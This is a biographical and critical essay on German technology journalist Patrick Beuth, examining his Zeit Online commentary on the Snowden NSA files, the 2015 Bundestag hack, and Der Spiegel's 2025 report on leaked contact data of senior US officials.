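# Patrick Beuth: A German Technology Journalist's Career at Zeit Online and Der Spiegel

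## Training, career and the years at Zeit Online

Patrick Beuth is a German journalist who writes about digital technology, above all surveillance and computer security. He wrote first for Zeit Online, the news website of the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, and later for Der Spiegel, the Hamburg-based news magazine. He is a different person from Peter Beuth, the Christian Democrat who served as interior minister of Hesse.

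Der Spiegel launched its website on 25 October 1994 as Spiegel Online. At first the site carried selected articles from the magazine, and from 1995 its staff also produced their own stories. The magazine and website had separate editorial teams until 2019, when the publisher aligned them. The site was renamed Der Spiegel in January 2020.

The known dates in Beuth's career come from bylines. He was writing for Zeit Online by October 2013, and on 12 May 2017 he shared a Die Zeit byline with Kai Biermann, Martin Klingst and Holger Stark on an article about Russian hackers. By March 2018 he was one of twelve reporters behind Der Spiegel's *Cyber Espionage Hits Berlin*, about a break-in at the German government's network. He probably changed employers between those two articles, but a byline is weaker evidence of employment than a contract, and the exact date is unconfirmed. His job titles at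 both publications, including his current one, are also unconfirmed, as are his education, his journalism training, any employers before Zeit Online, and any books or awards.

### The Snowden documents and the Kommentar of October 2013

Edward Snowden's leaks dominated Beuth's field in 2013. Snowden had worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence service that intercepts electronic communications. On 20 May he flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong, and he gave journalists, including Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras, a large store of the agency's secret files. The first articles came out in early June, and one of them described Prism, a program for obtaining users' data from American internet companies. Over the following months, newspapers in one country after another published what the files contained about their own readers.

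By the end of the year many Germans who wrote about internet policy were exasperated less with the NSA than with the lack of any reaction to it. Philipp Otto, the publisher of iRights.Media's yearbook on the subject, *Das Netz* (2013), wrote that far too little had happened. He opened the volume with a list of invented consequences: the American president has resigned, the British prime minister has apologized to Parliament in tears, the heads of the intelligence services are under indictment, and Maya the Bee has married Huckleberry Finn. Biermann's article in the same volume, on Angela Merkel and her ministers, is sarcastically titled "Alles prima mit Prism" (all fine with Prism).

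By 21 October, Beuth was making the same complaint in *The Federal Government Wants To Believe the NSA Lies* (2013). The piece was a Kommentar, the label German newspapers use to distinguish opinion from news. Sandra Alexander translated it for Watching America, a site that collects foreign press comment on the United States. Beuth relied on two stories that other newsrooms had just published, with no documents of his own, and asked why the German government was still so calm.

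The first came from Le Monde. In December 2012 and January 2013 alone, Beuth wrote, the NSA had recorded 70 million telephone conversations of French people. Were they all terrorists? "Of course not." Le Monde had also found clear signs that the agency singled out people whose work in business, politics or public administration made them interesting to Washington. The second story was Der Spiegel's, about Mexico. The NSA had read the Mexican cabinet's communications on diplomacy, the economy and questions of leadership, and in the summer of 2012 it had evaluated around 85,000 text messages sent by Enrique Peña Nieto and people close to him. (Beuth calls Peña Nieto the president. He took office only that December.)

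Beuth argues from this that American officials' defense of their programs as a fight against terrorism cannot be the whole truth, because no one would look for terrorists in the Mexican cabinet. The officials who offered that defense had also made inaccurate claims before. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, and the first Snowden story showed that it did. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had said surveillance helped stop 54 plots. In early October he conceded to another committee that not all of the 54 were plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. Neither man had lost his job. Beuth expected Alexander to leave "in allen Ehren" (with full honors), which the English translation rendered as "in all honesty".

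Beuth added that the German government had based its position on the word of these people. It held a written assurance that the NSA obeyed German law in Germany. It was also letting the two countries' intelligence services negotiate an agreement that would supposedly end American surveillance there. Meanwhile, France had summoned the US ambassador, Brazil's president Dilma Rousseff had cancelled a trip to the United States, and Mexico had denounced the spying as illegal. Beuth thought naivety no longer explained the German position, which he described as wearing blinkers.

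This is the strongest part of the piece, and it hardly needs the French figure, since a reader could accept it without believing any of Le Monde's story. If an official has misled his own legislature about the surveillance of his own citizens, a letter from his side about the surveillance of foreigners is very weak evidence.

Berlin's calm ended two days later, on the evening of 23 October, when Merkel's spokesman announced that the government had information that American services might be monitoring the chancellor's mobile phone, and that Merkel had called Barack Obama to complain. Inquiries by Der Spiegel had prompted the government's response. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring Merkel's communications and would not do so, but did not say whether it had done so in the past. On 24 October the foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, summoned the US ambassador.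 Beuth had praised the French on Monday for doing the same. Ronald Pofalla, the head of Merkel's chancellery, had relied on the NSA's written assurances in August and now ordered a review of them. The agreement between the intelligence services never came about.

Beuth was right that the government was credulous, and he said so before that was an easy position to take. The phone affair supports his charge less strongly than it may seem to. Germany's federal prosecutor investigated it and closed the case in June 2015, having found nothing that would stand up in court. The affair also concerned a politician, so it isn't evidence for the other half of his charge, about spying on economies.

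The French number held up much less well. It came from an NSA chart that counted records of who phoned whom and when. Beuth wrote that the agency recorded the conversations themselves, which is a far bigger claim. On 29 October Alexander told a committee of the House of Representatives that the European newspapers had completely misread the charts. He said the NSA had not collected this material on European citizens, and that much of it came from the services of NATO allies, which had gathered it in support of military operations and passed it on. Alexander was one of the two men Beuth had just called liars, so his word alone should not settle the matter. But Le Monde itself soon reported that the French foreign intelligence service did hand data to the NSA.

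An earlier German case also gave anyone writing about a similar chart in October reason to hedge. That summer, Der Spiegel had reported that the NSA was gathering about half a billion German communications records a month. In August, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, said the figure probably reflected its own collection abroad, which it shared with the Americans. Beuth covered Le Monde's story the day it appeared and gave its figure in his first line without a "reportedly".

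Beuth's evidence of economic espionage was Le Monde's remark about people in business and Der Spiegel's about the Mexican cabinet's economic communications. He was wrong to claim that Clapper and Alexander said not a word about the subject. Six weeks earlier, after reports that the NSA had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Clapper had openly acknowledged that American services collect information on economic and financial matters, but denied that they steal trade secrets to help American companies. Beuth has a better case on the substance. The German term *Wirtschaftsspionage* means spying on an economy by a state, whoever profits from it, and by that standard Clapper had conceded a good part of the charge. Nothing Beuth cites supports the version that angers most readers, in which a spy agency passes blueprints to a competitor.

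### Reading the NSA's strategy paper

A month later, Beuth had a primary document to work from. The New York Times had just published "SIGINT Strategy 2012–2016", a five-page paper from the Snowden files in which the NSA set out its aims for the coming years. The paper mentions both signals intelligence (SIGINT), the interception of communications, and human intelligence (HUMINT), the use of spies. Beuth's *NSA Provides Warning about Itself* (2013), published on 25 November, is a close reading of a few sentences from the paper.

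Beuth picks out three consecutive goals on encryption. The NSA wanted to counter the strong commercial encryption that had become common on networks. It also wanted to counter "indigenous cryptographic programs" by targeting the industries behind them with interception and spies, and to influence the world market for commercial encryption through business relationships, spies and partner services.

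He quotes a passage about the law from the third page. The agency wrote that for interception to work best, the legal and policy rules have to be "as adaptive and dynamic" as the technology it means to exploit. It added that it was aggressively pursuing legal authorities and a policy framework better suited to the information age.

That much is in the document, but Beuth's own interpretation begins with his German translation of it. This is clear from Tania Struetzel's English translation of his article, which gives the NSA's phrases in English. In several places they are narrower than his German wording.

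| The NSA's wording | Beuth's German, put back into English |
|---|---|
| "data we need from anyone, anytime, anywhere" | data about everyone, always, everywhere |
| "indigenous cryptographic programs" | existing encryption programs |
| "influence the global commercial encryption market" | target the worldwide market for encryption |
| "aggressively pursue legal authorities" | push "aggressively" for more powers |

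The first row matters most because Beuth's version of the phrase also appears at the top of the German article. The original sentence says that the NSA wants to be able to get the data it needs from any person. That is an enormous ambition, but wanting data about everybody all the time is a larger one, and the sentence doesn't state it, though the files gave people good reason to suspect it. In the second row, "indigenous" most naturally refers to cryptography that a country develops for itself, a fairly ordinary target for a foreign codebreaking service, while "existing encryption programs" sounds like the software on the reader's own laptop.

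In the third row, Beuth's German also omits the "second and third party partners" through whom the NSA hoped to work. The agency uses "second parties" for the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand services, and "third parties" for a wider group of countries that includes Germany. The phrase would have been useful to Beuth, who so often criticized the German government.

Beuth concludes from the encryption goals that the NSA aims to make encryption worthless, including technology it had partly created itself. He writes that journalists could then no longer contact their sources without endangering them, and that lawyers, their clients, and politicians who had relied on secure phones for delicate conversations would face the same problem.

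Beuth had some grounds for the word "worthless." Two of the three goals concern commercial products, the kind that banks and phone makers sell to everybody, and anyone who finds a weakness planted in such a product can exploit it. Beuth also had more evidence than this one paper. In September, The Guardian, The New York Times and ProPublica had reported that the NSA was spending about 250 million dollars a year on a program that included getting companies to make their products easier to exploit. But having these goals doesn't mean the NSA had achieved them. Snowden, who had seen more of the files than anybody writing about them, told readers of The Guardian in June that properly implemented strong encryption was one of the few things they could rely on. Beuth does write that sources are in danger only *if* encryption can no longer be trusted, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss the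 "if" and stop encrypting anything, which would have helped the NSA.

Beuth handles the legal passage more carefully, separating the document's wording from his own interpretation. German politicians had been saying that autumn that not everything technically possible is permitted or politically wise. Frank-Walter Steinmeier of the Social Democrats said it in the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 18 November. Westerwelle had said nearly the same when he summoned the ambassador, who then repeated it. Beuth contrasts this with what he takes to be the NSA's view, that it needs permission for everything that is possible. He marks that line as a paraphrase (*sinngemäß*), follows it with the actual wording, and only then says bluntly that the NSA wants laws that allow it everything it can do.

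Beuth's main point in the article is that it is the job of politics, not of intelligence services, to define what a society should look like.

An NSA lawyer could have replied that an agency seeking legal authorities accepts that somebody else decides whether to grant them, and that police forces and tax offices lobby for new powers all the time without being accused of wanting to design society. That reply works for an agency that asks in public, but the NSA wrote its strategy in secret, and the court that interpreted its powers largely sat in secret too. Voters and most legislators could not know how far the existing laws already stretched, and politics cannot define much under those conditions. Beuth puts forward a principle that the NSA's own director could have endorsed, and his conclusion would be harder to dismiss if he had spelled out this problem of secrecy.

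Beuth ends by warning American politicians to think hard before giving the agency yet more power. He also jokingly warns German politicians not to mistake the Snowden documents for a feasibility study, a line he credits to the blogger Markus Beckedahl. A government can read a description of total surveillance as a scandal, or as a list of things its own services might like to have. In October Beuth had accused Berlin of refusing to see what the Americans were doing, and by November he was also worried that it might copy them.

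### The Bundestag hack

The 2017 article in Die Zeit, "Merkel and the Fancy Bear", covered a different adversary, the hackers who had broken into the Bundestag's computer network two years earlier. According to *Bundestag Hack (2015)*, an entry in the online International cyber law: interactive toolkit, members of parliament received an email in early 2015 that looked like a United Nations news bulletin and came from a "UN.org" address. Clicking its link installed malware, which then spread through the network. The intruders were in the network for months before anyone noticed them in May. They took more than 16 gigabytes of data, including confidential emails, and reached a computer in Merkel's parliamentary office. Parliament later had to shut its system down for four days to repair it.

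German investigators blamed a Russian group known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, which the British authorities tie to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The International cyber law: interactive toolkit cites the article by Beuth and three colleagues for the detail that staff at the chancellery were convinced the hackers worked for Russia and considered responding. The article has four bylines, so it is unclear which reporter learned this. The work differs from Beuth's two texts of 2013, in which he interpreted material that other newsrooms had obtained.

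Merkel confirmed to parliament in May 2020 that hackers tied to the GRU had got into her email accounts and those of other members, according to OCCRP's *German Chancellor Confirms Russian Cyberattack from 2015* (2020). She said that such attacks "certainly do not make it easier" to improve relations with Moscow.

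## Reporting at Der Spiegel on security, platforms and artificial intelligence

Beuth is confirmed as one of several authors of two news reports from his time at Der Spiegel, one from 2018 on the break-in at the German government's network and one from March 2025 on the private data of three senior American officials. Both concern the security of government communications. Any articles he has written there about platforms or artificial intelligence are unconfirmed, as are his views on the risks of AI.

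### The private data of American officials

On 24 March 2025 Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, revealed that he had been reading the Trump administration's plans for an attack on the Houthis in Yemen. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, had apparently added him by mistake to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard were also in the chat.

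Two days later Beuth and five colleagues published *Hegseth, Waltz, Gabbard* (2025). They had found mobile numbers, email addresses and some passwords belonging to the three officials by using commercial people-search engines and customer data that hackers had stolen and that had been posted online. Most of the numbers and addresses were apparently still in use. Some led to Instagram and LinkedIn profiles, and the officials' details had also been used to open Dropbox accounts and profiles in running apps.

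The Washington Examiner's *Private data of top US officials including Hegseth and Waltz found online* quotes the reporters as writing that Hegseth's details were "particularly easy" to find. A company that supplies personal information for marketing sent them his mobile number and Gmail address. The Hill's *German outlet reportedly finds Trump officials' private contact info online* reports that the address appeared in more than 20 publicly accessible leaks, in some cases with a password, and that the search also led to a recently deleted WhatsApp account. The same company supplied Waltz's details, which led to his accounts on Microsoft Teams, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and Signal. The leaked databases also contained several passwords listed with his email address.

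Anyone could have got Hegseth's number by paying a marketing firm, so The Hill's report that the email addresses and phone numbers were on the "dark web" made them sound harder to reach than they were.

Der Spiegel did not print the numbers, addresses or passwords. The reporters told all three officials what they had found but did not check whether the email passwords still worked, according to *Personal data of senior US national security officials is freely available*, by the Ukrainian news site Babel. They were right not to check, because that would have meant trying to get into the officials' accounts, but it means the passwords are the least certain part of the finding. A password in a stolen customer database is usually the one a person chose for that company's service, and it opens their email only if they also used it there and have not changed it since.

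The US National Security Council replied that Waltz's accounts and passwords had been changed in 2019. Gabbard's office said that her data had leaked nearly ten years earlier, and that she had not used the platforms for several years and had since changed her passwords several times. According to Babel, however, the reporters found that somebody had used a private Google account of hers about two weeks before. This casts some doubt on whether her old accounts were dormant, but it doesn't show that an old password would still have worked.

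Even if both replies are true, the phone numbers are still a risk, because an attacker trying to put spyware on a phone can start from a working number and doesn't need a password. Private email also mattered more than it first appeared to. On 1 April The Washington Post reported that Waltz and his staff had used Gmail for government communications.

### Could foreign agents have read the chat?

The reporters also inferred that foreign agents could conceivably have been reading along while the three officials discussed the strike. A forum post titled *Private data and passwords of high-ranking US security politicians found online* quotes the German summary alongside an English translation. The summary says that the leaks "demonstrably" (*nachweislich*) affect the three officials, that most of the numbers and addresses are "probably" (*wohl*) still in use, and that it is "conceivable" (*denkbar*)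 that agents read the chat. Der Spiegel's English summary omits "demonstrably" but keeps both hedges.

The route they had in mind is technically sound. Signal encrypts messages between phones but decrypts them on the recipient's phone, where spyware can copy them however good the encryption is. An attacker would still have had to get spyware onto a phone that one of the officials used for the chat and make it run. Some of the numbers the reporters found, including Waltz's, had Signal accounts, which offered a possible starting point, but the reporters presented no evidence that anyone had infected a phone.

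It is also doubtful that the discovery changes much for the most dangerous attackers. Russian or Chinese intelligence could probably get an American defense secretary's mobile number without a marketing firm's help. Cheap access matters more for smaller services and criminals, who have fewer other ways to find such numbers. The English summary calls the discovery a "grave, previously unknown security breach" at the highest levels in Washington, but "breach" is a strong word, because the stolen data came from companies' customer records and the reporters had not uncovered a break-in at any government system. Carelessness is the better charge, because people planning air strikes were apparently still using contact details that strangers could look up.

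Der Spiegel described such surveillance only as a possibility, but others went much further. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and former Air Force brigadier general, guaranteed on CNN, with 99.99 percent confidence, that Russia and China were monitoring two of the phones. Der Spiegel's article more accurately reflects what was known that week.

In May, the technology news site 404 Media reported a different weakness. It said a hacker had broken into the modified version of Signal that administration officials were using, which is made by the Israeli company TeleMessage. The hack does not confirm the reporters' theory about spyware, because an intruder at the company would not have needed to infect anyone's phone.
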